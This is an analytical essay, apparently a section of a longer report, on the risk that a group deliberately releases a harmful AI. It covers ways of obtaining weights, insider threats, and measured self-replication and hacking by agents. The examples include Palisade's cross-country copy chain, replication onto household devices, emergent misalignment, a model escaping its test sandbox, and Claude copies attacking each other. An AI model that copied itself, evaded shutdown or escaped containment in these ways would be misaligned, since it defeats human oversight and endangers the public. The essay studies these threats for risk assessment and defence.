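This is the company's own account of its security, and outsiders have little to check it against. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises Anthropic for giving a vague estimate of what it would spend on containment instead of a measurable target. Google DeepMind's framework recommends security levels from roughly SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. But ailabwatch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety plans, found no details that would make those plans credible.

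Protection against states is much further off. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls securing weights against the strongest attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is an early attempt to specify what SL5 would involve. This could matter even if no doomsday group attacked a company directly, because a state that stole a model might guard it less carefully than the company had, making it easier for such a group to obtain.

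RAND knew of one or arguably two cases in which one of the most capable models of its time had permanently leaked. These were a model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. People who had received a copy legitimately apparently leaked both.

### A sympathiser on the inside

Kallenborn and Ackerman warn about a radicalised computer scientist with access to the right data centre. Their warning applies to copying an AI as well as to building one, and copying takes far less skill.

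Their broader account of motives makes insiders look even more important. They think at least a handful of the world's eight billion people almost certainly want humanity to end, but individuals rarely have the means to end it. Groups have more means, but their members have to share an ideology, and very few ideologies call for killing everyone. An insider could hold a belief that nobody else shares and still have access to what thousands of colleagues have built.

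An insider who releases a powerful AI might be a sect member who gets a job at an AI company, or an employee who comes to believe that the company's AI deserves its freedom. Some people who work in AI openly welcome a successor to humanity, but none is known to have planned a release, and suspecting all of them would be unfair and useless.

The risk of a deliberate release depends heavily on how many people have access to the AI's weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in a million would release an AI if they could. If 5,000 employees can each copy the weights, the chance that at least one of them would do it is about 0.5 percent. If only 50 can, the chance falls to 0.005 percent. This calculation assumes that no group is trying to place its members at AI companies, and it treats employees as a random sample of the population, which they aren't.

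Limiting access is one of the most effective defences. RAND recommends that companies aiming for its security level 3 (SL3) cut the number of people who can reach the model's weights, and have other employees work through software that makes copying difficult. Most employees can do their jobs this way, since using a model seldom requires reading its weights.

Requiring two people to authorise access adds to this protection. At Anthropic, a second employee has to approve any request for access to the weights. A lone insider would have to deceive or recruit a colleague, and a colleague asked to help cause a catastrophe might report them. The rule works less well if the second person approves requests out of habit.

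Vetting is harder to get right. Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest that organisations responsible for humanity's safety should watch for staff who show extreme misanthropy. But people can hide their views or change them after being hired, and most who hold a bleak philosophy would never hurt anyone. Thiergart says US government security clearances take too long for AI companies, which also employ many foreign citizens in critical positions. She thinks the industry needs a new system, and that strict rules about who may know what would slow research too much.

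Anthropic said in its February report that its protections cover unsophisticated insiders but not "sophisticated" ones. It defines these as people who have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Those employees would be the most useful to a doomsday group. The company's own policy, which already covered these models, sets a higher standard. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy requires protection against insiders and recommends that the whole industry reach SL4, with safeguards that apply even to the chief executive.

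An insider might not have to copy the AI. Disabling its safeguards while it ran on the company's own computers could be enough, and Anthropic's trouble with its filters shows how long such a change can go unnoticed. That was an accident, and the models involved could not have caused a catastrophe by themselves. But one setting had turned off both the filters and the means of discovering that they were off. An independent record of which safeguards are running would help against both accidents and sabotage.

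### Training a model

Training a leading model from scratch is the most expensive way to get one. Rescorla puts the cost at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and *AI Security Priorities* puts it at hundreds of millions once data and engineering are included. A group would also need people who know how to train such a model. Much of that knowledge is unpublished, although RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that it is harder to protect than model weights. Some of it could leak in a brief conversation or from a glance at a screen.

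The computation needed to train a model to any given level of ability is falling quickly. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the best model of early 2023, took about 21 trillion trillion calculations. GLM-4.7, an open-weight model from December 2025, took about a fifth as many and scored far higher on Epoch's index, 145 against 126. A wealthy sect might eventually be able to afford to train a model as good as today's best.

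Such a group would have little reason to train a powerful AI from scratch. By the time it could afford to, it could probably download a better model for free and retrain it for its own purposes at a small fraction of the original cost. Training from scratch would make sense only if developers stopped publishing capable models, or if the group wanted a kind of AI that nobody else was building.

Getting enough computing power is another obstacle. RAND cites an estimate that training GPT-4 would have taken a single specialised chip thousands of years. A developer would therefore need thousands of chips running for months. Few groups could buy that many without attracting attention, so a malicious group would probably have to rent them from a cloud company.

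Governments could require cloud companies to check who rents the computers used to train powerful AI. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers and report those who train very large models. It had not finalized the rule by mid-2025. The proposal did not cover American customers, so a sect in Ohio could have rented computers from a Seattle company without these checks.

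Checking cloud customers is a better defence against a group training its own AI than against the other routes. A cloud company can hardly overlook a new customer who wants ten thousand chips for half a year. But a customer who rents a few machines to run a downloaded model looks the same as thousands of legitimate businesses, and the company can't tell from a name what the customer intends to do with the model.

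### Which route would suit a group like Aum Shinrikyo?

Aum had money, several capable scientists and a poor record with complicated equipment. It spent about $7 million on its failed election campaign. At AISI's price for GLM-5.2, that would pay for about 150,000 simulated cyberattacks, but only 7 percent of a $100 million training run.

Downloading an open-weight model would be by far the easiest way for such a group to get an AI that it could release. The group could afford the computers, its members could learn to run the model, and they would not have to tell any outsider what they were doing. The barrier is that open-weight models have limited ability, and this barrier weakens with every new model.

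Misusing a hosted service comes second. It would cost even less and give the group a better AI, but the company running the service could switch the AI off, so this route would be more useful for getting advice than for a release.

The third easiest route is to find an insider. Aum recruited young science graduates, and a similar group today might convert someone who worked at an AI company. It would need luck, because few employees can reach the weights and the recruit might also have to win over a colleague. Breaking in from outside would be harder, since it would take the skills of a good criminal hacking syndicate, which Aum's chemists and doctors did not have. Training a model would be the hardest route.

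This order assumes that an open-weight model would be capable enough. If only the newest closed models could cause a catastrophe, finding an insider would move to the top, because a downloaded model would be too weak and the group couldn't keep a hosted one. The group could also wait several months for an open model to catch up. Waiting would carry almost no risk for a sect with no deadline, but it wouldn't have been possible for Aum, which attacked the subway because it expected a police raid within days.

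## What could an AI do once it had been released?

In April 2023 somebody gave an AI agent called ChaosGPT the goals of destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. The agent was a modified version of Auto-GPT, a free program that makes a language model write its own instructions and then follow them. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, it used GPT-3.5, which OpenAI runs on its own computers.

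ChaosGPT planned to search Google for the most destructive weapons, write an article about them and work out how to use them, according to Futurism. It then enlisted a second AI agent to help with the research, but Greek Reporter says the agent replied that it was only interested in promoting peace. ChaosGPT tried to trick it into helping, failed, and went back to Google. By the time Vice published *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'*, the experiment's only effect on the world had been two tweets posted to an account with 19 followers.

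The agent had little more than a search engine and a Twitter account, and GPT-3.5 could not break an enormous goal into workable steps. OpenAI could have cut off its access at any moment. The person who started it could presumably have stopped it too, so this was hardly a release. Posting a video of it suggests that the person meant it more as a stunt than as a serious attempt to cause a catastrophe.

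ChaosGPT's failure is poor evidence of what newer AIs could do. In late 2023, the best models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, but by mid-2025 the best models succeeded more than 40 percent of the time, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Researchers have since had much better agents attempt parts of ChaosGPT's third goal, staying alive.

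### What a released AI needs in order to last

A released AI needs computers to run on. Somebody has to pay for them, unless the AI breaks into other people's. If it runs in only one place, anyone who finds that place can switch it off, so it also needs to copy itself and keep the copies running. In 2024 the research organisation METR gave the name "rogue replication" to the threat of AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown.

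The people who release an AI can rent computers for it and leave it money. But the police could trace the payments, and the cloud company could then close the account. To keep running after that, the AI would have to find new computers for itself.

RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI published in 2025, divides self-replication into 20 groups of tasks, which cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computers, getting a copy to run on them and keeping it there. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial companies require and buying time on a cloud company's machines. On 11 of the 20 groups, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

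The models did best at getting money and computers, and worst at installing copies and keeping them running. Those strengths are less useful to a doomsday group, which could provide the money itself but would need the AI to do the rest. The UK AI Security Institute also stressed that its tasks are simplified, and thought the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in order without anyone noticing. It saw no model try to copy itself spontaneously, which is reassuring about accidents but not about deliberate release.

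### From separate steps to a working chain

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested the whole sequence at once. They instructed each agent to break into another computer on a closed network and set up a working copy of a model there without human help. The closed models could not access their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B, a Chinese open-weight model.

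| Closed model | Released | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Among open-weight models, Qwen3.5-122B copied itself in 19 percent of attempts, and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B did so in 33 percent. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused, and Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 times out of 124. A group that had already removed an open model's safety training would not face these refusals.

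A released AI's copies could make further copies. Air and colleagues gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, which was running on a computer in Canada. It broke into a computer in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a computer in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The chain ran for 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it.

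Like an epidemic, such a chain grows only if each copy produces more than one successor on average. If a third of attempts succeed and every copy makes one attempt, each copy produces a third of a successor on average, and the chain soon ends. If every copy makes four attempts, the average rises to 1.3 and the population grows. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell to 9 percent against a second target and 6 percent against a third. At 6 percent, a copy would need 17 attempts on average to replace itself. An AI that can keep trying could make that many, provided it has enough machines to attack.

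Finding those machines is probably the main obstacle. The researchers gave the agent the address of each test computer, which had one easily exploited flaw and no defences. Only a small share of the servers on the internet have chips that could run these models. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, offensive cybersecurity specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected a far less scary result on a company network with even moderate monitoring. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, another expert, Watkins, said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly copy itself at present because it needs too much computing power.

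### Small models on cheap machines

The most capable models are huge and need rare hardware, so few places could run one after its release, while models small enough to run almost anywhere are less able to do damage or get past defences.

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) suggests that the second kind may soon spread very widely. Zhou and Freeman studied whether AIs could copy themselves to cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. Working out how to run a model on unfamiliar hardware is hard for ordinary malicious software, but in their tests at Anthropic, a small model managed it on eight of nine types.

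In four of five test runs, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 spread a model much smaller than itself to all eight machines on an isolated network, and in the fifth it reached seven, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻. The tests were simplified, and KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. Small models can do many of the individual steps but still make mistakes when they string them together. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that small models able to carry their own weights from device to device may follow soon after.

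An AI running across hijacked consumer devices would be hard to get rid of but very slow. Zhou and Freeman linked 15 television boxes costing $55 each and ran a mid-sized model across them. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 400-token answer would take about 17 minutes. One criminal network has controlled more than two million devices, many of them boxes of this type. According to 华尔街见闻, the researchers calculated that a network that large could run about 133,000 copies of the model, with a combined output equal to that of only about 40 high-end data centre chips.

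An AI that runs across home computers and takes 17 minutes per answer could still send a great many fraudulent emails. It would have far too little computing power to train a better AI, and it would be too slow for any plan that needs quick reactions. It might survive for years without becoming much more dangerous than it was on the day its owners released it.

The strongest models could do more harm, but they are mostly inside AI companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust. It expected this to change substantially within months, and the report is now about nine months old. METR considered only AIs acting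 alone, and an employee who wanted the deployment to succeed could help it get past some of the barriers.

AI companies have relaxed their rules about self-replication. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy used to list self-replication among the abilities that would require stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI also studies self-replication, but does not let the results delay a release.

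### Would it do what its releasers wanted?

An AI that survives after its release is only useful to a doomsday group if it keeps working towards a catastrophe. The group could try to make the AI malevolent, so that it wants to hurt people without further orders. One line of research suggests that this might be surprisingly easy to start but hard to do well.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained several models to write computer code with security holes in it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later study of the same effect, says that the models also began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, and it was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a Qwen model built for programming. Training on secure code did not cause it, and neither did training on equally insecure code that the researchers presented as teaching material.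 The effect seems to depend on whether the examples show an assistant harming the person it is supposed to help.

The effect persists in newer models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the training on four families of models, including Qwen3.5, whose largest version has 397 billion weights. For each version, the researchers collected 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions. Alignment fell in all four families after training on insecure code.

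Someone who wants a hostile AI might therefore get one without teaching it hostility directly. But these experiments mostly measure answers to questions, and an answer that humans deserve to die doesn't show that the model would spend six months trying to kill them.

The hostility also varies from question to question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, and they could partly predict where the hostility would appear from the model's internal activity before the narrow training. This suggests that the people doing the training don't fully choose what their AI will be hostile about, because some of the pattern was already there. Their AI might threaten a stranger in one conversation and help a hospital repair its computers in the next.

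A broadly hostile AI would have no particular reason to spare its owners either. It might lie to them, refuse to work or sabotage their plan. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Anthropic trained an AI to seek reward in order to find out how badly it would behave. An AI like that could do terrible things, but it would be trying to get a high score rather than cause a catastrophe, and it would have little reason to cause one if it could get the score by faking the evidence.

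A competent group would probably do better with an obedient AI than a malevolent one. The group would remove the safety training, state the goal in plain words, as ChaosGPT's user did, and rely on the AI's willingness to follow instructions. In Palisade's chain across four countries, the copies passed on the original instruction intact through three rounds of copying. However, that took less than three hours, and the instruction was only to make another copy. "Destroy civilisation" leaves far more to interpretation, and after a year there would be nobody to correct a copy that had interpreted it oddly.

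Copies can also change what they hand down. In Anthropic's tests, copies left their successors notes about problems they had solved, which raised the success rate for setting up a model from 45 percent to as much as 84 percent, according to 华尔街见闻. Such notes make a population of AIs better at spreading, but mistakes can also accumulate in them. And since copies that spend their time spreading will leave more successors than copies that spend it on sabotage, the population might gradually stop pursuing its owners' goal. Nobody has run such an experiment long enough to find out.

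The copies might not cooperate, either. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes a test in which Anthropic asked three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The copies attacked one another with self-replicating malware, though their dispute was about programming and they were not trying to hurt anyone. A thousand copies told to end the world however they thought best might get in each other's way at least as much.

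None of this makes an erratic AI safe, because a nihilist with no precise aim could accept all of these faults.

### Could it cause human extinction?

In 2025 RAND examined whether an AI could wipe out humanity by starting a nuclear war, creating and spreading diseases, or deliberately altering the climate. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, it concluded that this would be possible but extremely difficult. The researchers thought nuclear war and climate change unlikely to kill everyone, and considered pandemics a bigger threat. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist, argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a little mathematics shows how hard it would be to cause human extinction.

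Killing everyone would be difficult because people are numerous and live almost everywhere. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of them, a far higher share than any known epidemic has killed, would still leave about 800,000 alive. The AI would then have to hunt down the survivors without the industries it had relied on. RAND's conclusion is only about extinction, though, and a disaster that left 800,000 survivors would satisfy nearly everyone who wants a catastrophe.

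According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND thought an AI could cause considerable devastation, but only if somebody programmed it to do so, gave it enough access to critical systems, and granted it the power to make decisions. A deliberate release meets the first condition by definition.

Later progress has weakened the second. RAND's wording suggests that people would have to give the AI access, but Palisade's agents gained it themselves, though only on computers with no defences. Air and colleagues also point to Mythos, which found and exploited real software flaws on its own and escaped from Anthropic's sealed test environment.

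People are meeting the third condition for business reasons. The UK AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AIs to financial services. It found that the tools published between December 2024 and July 2025 gave AIs increasing freedom to act, including to transfer assets. An AI that can transfer money can hire people, though this is much less power than the ability to launch missiles.

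AIs have also become better at the science behind RAND's most worrying scenario. AISI found that people with no scientific training had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan in virology when they used the best models instead of the internet alone. The most advanced models were also up to 90 percent better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Aum Shinrikyo's failures show how hard it is to turn a plan into a weapon. A released AI could not do the physical work itself, so it would need automated laboratories, or people who were willing to do the work or didn't know its purpose.

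Those advances make a terrible pandemic easier, but they do little about the last 800,000 people. That part of RAND's reasoning still stands.

The best reply is that RAND's scenarios require an AI to kill everyone at once. One contributor to the discussion of *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a response on LessWrong, argues that extinction becomes easy once an AI has taken control of the population. The AI could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in past genocides with quite simple technology. It could also have a small group build weapons under a false pretext. If humanity could never regain control, the AI could take as long as it liked.

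This is right, but an AI would first have to gain lasting control over eight billion people, many of them armed, and nobody has shown how a released AI would do that. The argument does matter for what would happen after an AI gained control. An AI that had seized power by accident might have no reason to kill the survivors, whereas one that a sect had released to end human life would have a reason if it had kept the sect's goal.

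### Would stronger AIs stop it?

Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, so a group that downloaded its AI would face governments and companies with newer models. These defenders would also have far more computers and help from the firms that built the newer models. The UK AI Security Institute calls this kind of head start an "adaptation buffer". Defenders could use it to search for flaws with a strong AI and repair them before a weaker one finds them.

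This is a good argument for most of the ways a group might get an AI, but it fails if an insider releases a company's newest model, because then the defenders may have nothing better. It also assumes that having the more capable AI is enough. An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to protect everything that matters, including machines that nobody looks after. A strong AI may find a flaw in a television box within minutes, but the flaw will stay if the manufacturer has stopped issuing updates and the owner has never heard of them.

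Speed is an even bigger problem. In Palisade's tests, making one copy took 30 to 60 minutes. Air and colleagues compare this with the ten days that organisations typically took to detect an intruder, a 2024 figure from the security company Mandiant. Ten days is enough time to make at least 240 copies one after another, and vastly more if each copy keeps making others. Copying a model leaves signs, such as enormous file transfers, but companies that work with AI move large models every day. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told The Guardian, as Futurism reports, that the world is rapidly approaching the point where no one could shut down a rogue AI.

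The household version would give defenders more time. Zhou and Freeman expect such an AI to take days to double its numbers. If each doubling took three days, growing from one device to two million would take 21 doublings, or about nine weeks. Defenders could use those weeks only if somebody noticed the spread, and people rarely investigate a slow television box.

Defenders could respond faster by letting their own AIs act without waiting for approval. An AI with authority to disconnect a network could contain an intruder in minutes. It could also take a hospital or a power company offline by mistake, and an attacker who knew this might try to provoke such a mistake. People have to decide how much authority to give a defending AI, and they would much rather do so before an attack than during one.

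Defenders can also prevent a catastrophe without eliminating every copy. A released AI running on a million television boxes is just a nuisance as long as it can't reach power grids, weapons or laboratories, and there are far fewer of those to protect. Firms and governments can isolate the most important systems from the internet, which works against any AI that has no human accomplice on site.

Defenders may also get some practice before anyone releases an AI to cause a catastrophe. Air and colleagues point out that criminals and state-backed hackers already use self-spreading software and have a strong incentive to add AI to it. A chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B rents for only one or two dollars an hour. Many more people want money or secrets than want the world to end, so the first self-spreading AI that causes serious trouble will probably belong to a thief or a spy. Its owner would want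 the victims' computers to keep working, at least until any ransom was paid.

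## How likely is a deliberate release?

The likelihood of a deliberate release depends on how much harm it has to do to count. Someone has already told an AI agent, ChaosGPT, to destroy humanity, but it only managed to post two tweets. Other people will almost certainly try the same with better models, many of them out of curiosity. Few will want or expect a catastrophe, so most of these attempts won't count as deliberate releases. A release that kills thousands of people is much less likely than a stunt like ChaosGPT, and one that ends civilisation is less likely still.

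### Kallenborn and Ackerman's ratings

Kallenborn and Ackerman concentrate on extinction and the global collapse of civilisation. They rate their three pathways by how much the attackers must want such an outcome, how capable the attackers must be, and how far success depends on circumstances outside the attackers' control. They call the ratings preliminary.

| Pathway | Wish to end humanity or civilisation | Capability | Dependence on circumstances |
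|---|---|---|---|
| Existential attack | Attackers need it | Extraordinary, far beyond a typical terrorist group or even a state-sponsored one | High if the plan is to provoke a nuclear war, because leaders must react as the attackers expect |
| Existential spoiler | Attackers often need it, though some would have narrower political reasons | Modest | Very high, because another danger must already be close |
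| Systemic harm | Attackers don't need it | Anywhere from low to high | Usually higher when capability is lower |

The less capable attackers are, the more they depend on luck. A crude assassination could start a war between great powers, but only if those powers were already close to fighting. Attackers who don't want to wait for such a moment need much greater capabilities. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause extinction or global collapse in the near to medium term. Ackerman told Stone in 2023 that he wouldn't lose sleep over the threat at the moment.

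Kallenborn and Ackerman acknowledge that the evidence for this verdict is thin. Nobody would be left to study an attack that killed everyone, so researchers can learn only from failures, and a group that succeeded might be quite different from the ones that failed.

### What has changed since 2023

In 2023 Kallenborn and Ackerman put the immediate risk from superintelligence at zero because none existed. They expected the risk to rise once somebody built one and to keep rising as knowledge of the method spread, while governments and companies tried to contain it. Ackerman told Stone that an AI able to destroy humanity on its own could be five or fifty years away, or might never exist.

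Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, but a less capable AI could also do terrible damage. Since 2023, AI agents have learned to break into poorly defended computers and install working copies of a model on them. Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months. A risk assessment that treats the risk as zero until superintelligence arrives would leave out both developments.

Kallenborn and Ackerman also say that terrorists would find any future technology harder to use if it needed rare resources, or skills that take years of practice to acquire. AI is easier to use on both counts than they had reason to assume, because a competent programmer can run a downloaded model on some rented computers. They suggested in their article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative that other people's breakthroughs, made for harmless purposes, might eventually bring such weapons within terrorists'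 reach. Commercial developers have since done much of that work for anyone who wants to run an agent.

There is no public evidence that any group is preparing a release, and no one has shown that an AI could bring down civilisation after one. The present risk of extinction through deliberate release is therefore still very low, but it can no longer be called zero on the grounds that the technology doesn't exist. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) writes that further breakthroughs are likely to make even more devastating weapons possible.

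### How the number of capable people affects the risk

Suppose that N actors, each a person or a group, could release an AI capable of causing a catastrophe, and that each has the same small probability p of trying and succeeding in any given year. The chance that a particular actor doesn't is 1 − p. If the actors don't influence one another, the chance that none does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Torres's calculation about 500 people with doomsday buttons works the same way.

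The table uses a p of one in a million. All the inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured either number.

| Capable actors (N) | Chance of a catastrophe in one year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | More than 99.9% |

The last row has more people than the first, but each person is no more dangerous. A dangerous closed model that a thousand employees could copy would belong in the first row, and publishing its weights could move it to the last row within days.

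The physician John Sotos applied the same formula to biotechnology in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017). He wanted to estimate how long technical civilisations survive, on Earth or elsewhere, because that affects how many others we should expect to hear from. He writes E for the number of people or groups able to end civilisation and P for the yearly chance that each of them does. On average, a civilisation lasts about 1/(E × P) years. If P is one in a million, a civilisation with a thousand such actors would last about a thousand years, and one with a million would last about a year.

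Sotos used PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to estimate E, the number of people capable of destroying a civilisation. He found that the median civilisation would survive for decades to centuries, even with optimistic assumptions about how people behave. The result is very sensitive to those assumptions. For a civilisation with a million capable people to have an even chance of lasting a century, each person's yearly probability of destroying it would have to be about one in 144 million.

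Sotos's E may be much too high. People who publish papers on genetics have relevant skills, but very few of them could make a disease that ends civilisation. Counting the people who can run a downloaded AI would overstate N in the same way. Millions of people could run one, but none of them could cause a catastrophe by releasing it until an available model is capable of causing one.

### Independence and equal skill

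The formula treats attempts as independent, but many could fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that no available AI can cause a catastrophe, and a 10 percent chance that one can, in which case each actor has a ten-in-a-million chance of causing one each year. Each actor's average yearly chance is still one in a million. With a thousand actors, the total yearly risk stays at about 0.1 percent, but with a million actors it falls from 63 percent to 10 percent. The high figures at the bottom of the table therefore depend on independence much more than the low ones at the top.

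A failed release might give other people the idea and show them what to do differently, but it would also warn defenders, who could fix the weaknesses it exposed. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much the public learns about the attempt and how quickly defenders act.

Unequal skill can make little difference to the total risk. Suppose that out of a million people, ten each have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the rest have none. The average is still one in a million, and the yearly risk is 65 percent, compared with 63 percent if everyone had the same chance. But it would be very hard to estimate that average by studying ordinary people, because almost everyone in the sample would have a zero chance.

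*Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026) describes Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson's model of biological attacks, which treats an attack as a series of steps: the attacker has to have the idea, carry it out and test it, avoid capture, and expand it to a global scale. Each step is harder for someone with few resources. Sandberg and Nelson conclude that the few powerful actors are more likely to get through all the steps than the many weak ones, though they accept that better technology could change this.

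Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has five steps and a weak actor has a 10 percent chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is one in 100,000. A strong actor with an 80 percent chance at each step would succeed about a third of the time, making one strong actor as dangerous as about 33,000 weak ones. If AI raised the weak actor's chance at each step to 30 percent, the chance of completing all five would rise 243-fold, to about one in 400. The weak actor would still probably fail, but help that seems modest at any single step can greatly increase the overall risk if it applies to every step.

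Experience will narrow the range of plausible answers slowly. If the true risk were 63 percent a year, there would be only a 5 percent chance of three quiet years in a row, so three such years would be strong evidence that the risk was lower. They would be almost no help in judging whether it was 1 percent or 0.1 percent. The years since ChaosGPT don't provide even this much evidence, because no AI able to cause such a catastrophe was available to release.

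### The apocalyptic residual

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for actors who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. These are the people who might make p greater than zero.

Bostrom explains why such people matter with a thought experiment called "easy nukes". He imagines that physics had turned out differently, and that anybody could cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Most people would never do it, but many cities would still be destroyed. Bostrom argues that in a large enough population, somebody will choose almost any action, however immoral or self-defeating. Some would act out of ideological hatred, revenge or delusion, some to extort money, and some just to see what would happen. After the first explosion, the idea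 would occur to many more people.

A weapon that does more damage per use can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to use. Bostrom compares two cases in which a team of five semi-skilled people has to work for a year to make a weapon. If the team produces one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it produces a disease that can kill billions from a single release, civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, because one successful team would be enough. He counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15 percent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people) dies, or if the world loses more than half of its economic output for over a decade.

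Today's open-weight models are easy to release but can't do damage on that scale. If a published model could, the situation would resemble the case of the disease. Bostrom doesn't claim that such a technology will ever exist, as the economist Robin Hanson points out in his Overcoming Bias blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. But Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it won't.

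His argument makes it very plausible that some of the world's eight billion people would destroy civilisation if they could, but it doesn't show that any of them can. Suppose one person in 100 million is willing, which makes 80 people. If ability is independent of willingness and one person in 10,000 is able, the expected number who are both is 0.008. If one person in ten is able, it is eight. In reality, willingness and ability are connected. Rage or delusion can make someone less capable of a long technical project, but determined people can also acquire abilities, as Asahara did by recruiting scientists.

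The residual is probably smaller for an AI release than for easy nukes. An extortionist could threaten one city after another with a bomb, but would have nothing left to bargain with after giving up control of an AI. Someone who wanted revenge on one city would have little use for a weapon that might kill everyone. That leaves the people who just want to see what would happen. ChaosGPT suggests that some exist, although its user had no reason to expect that anybody would die.

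### Does an attack need a group?

Kallenborn and Ackerman find it reassuring that causing a catastrophe would usually require a group, and that few ideologies could unite one around extinction. People join ordinary violent groups for many reasons besides belief, such as following a brother or a lover, or looking for excitement. But Kallenborn and Ackerman think people would rarely, if ever, accept the destruction of the world for such reasons.

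Ideologies that call for extinction may be even rarer than the standard examples suggest. FJehn cites research by Justin Meggitt, who warns that the label "apocalyptic terrorism" produces false positives, since groups such as the Islamic State stress or play down the end of the world as their fortunes change. Even Aum's aims are disputed. Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members after the subway attack and concluded that they didn't want to annihilate humanity. According to FJehn's summary, they expected other powers to cause a nuclear apocalypse, and hoped to survive it and hold power in Japan. Lifton instead holds that Aum meant to start the war itself, but Aum didn't want everyone to die in either account.

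Groups also have trouble keeping plots secret. RISE's plot in Chicago ended when recruits went to the police. If each of ten members independently had a 10 percent chance of informing on the others in a given year, the plan would have only a 35 percent chance of staying secret for that year. Aum shows that fear and devotion can keep people quiet for much longer, and that a group's members don't all have to share its aim. Most of Aum's members knew nothing about the weapons.

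Capable AI agents weaken the group argument because they can do work that would otherwise need accomplices. An agent can write software, research a target and keep working overnight, all without needing an ideology. If its owner has removed its safety training, it is unlikely to refuse or to warn anyone. An ordinary commercial model is less dependable because it may refuse, as ChaosGPT's helper did, and the company running it can report the customer.

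Releasing an AI also takes fewer people than making a biological or chemical weapon, because most of the preparation happens on computers. One good programmer could retrain a downloaded model and run it. Kallenborn and Ackerman wrote that a lone attacker would "currently" find it much harder than a group would to cause existential harm, but they said technology might one day produce a "superempowered individual".

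If one person in ten million wants a catastrophe, there are roughly 800 such people in the world. If causing one takes a group of five, they have to find one another without attracting attention. If an AI can replace the other four members, each of the 800 who has the skill becomes a possible attacker. The number of possible attackers could therefore increase greatly even if no more people want a catastrophe.

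An AI can't replace everything that accomplices do. It can't carry equipment or work in an ordinary laboratory, and somebody has to pay for its computers. A lone attacker also has nobody to notice when a plan makes no sense, and has to stay committed through months of work, which may be difficult for someone in the kind of crisis that makes a person want a catastrophe. No study has yet compared lone attackers who use AI agents with groups of people on a long and violent project. The group argument is still considerably reassuring about plans that need physical work, but much less so about an AI that could do its damage through computers.

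### Would they choose a disease instead?

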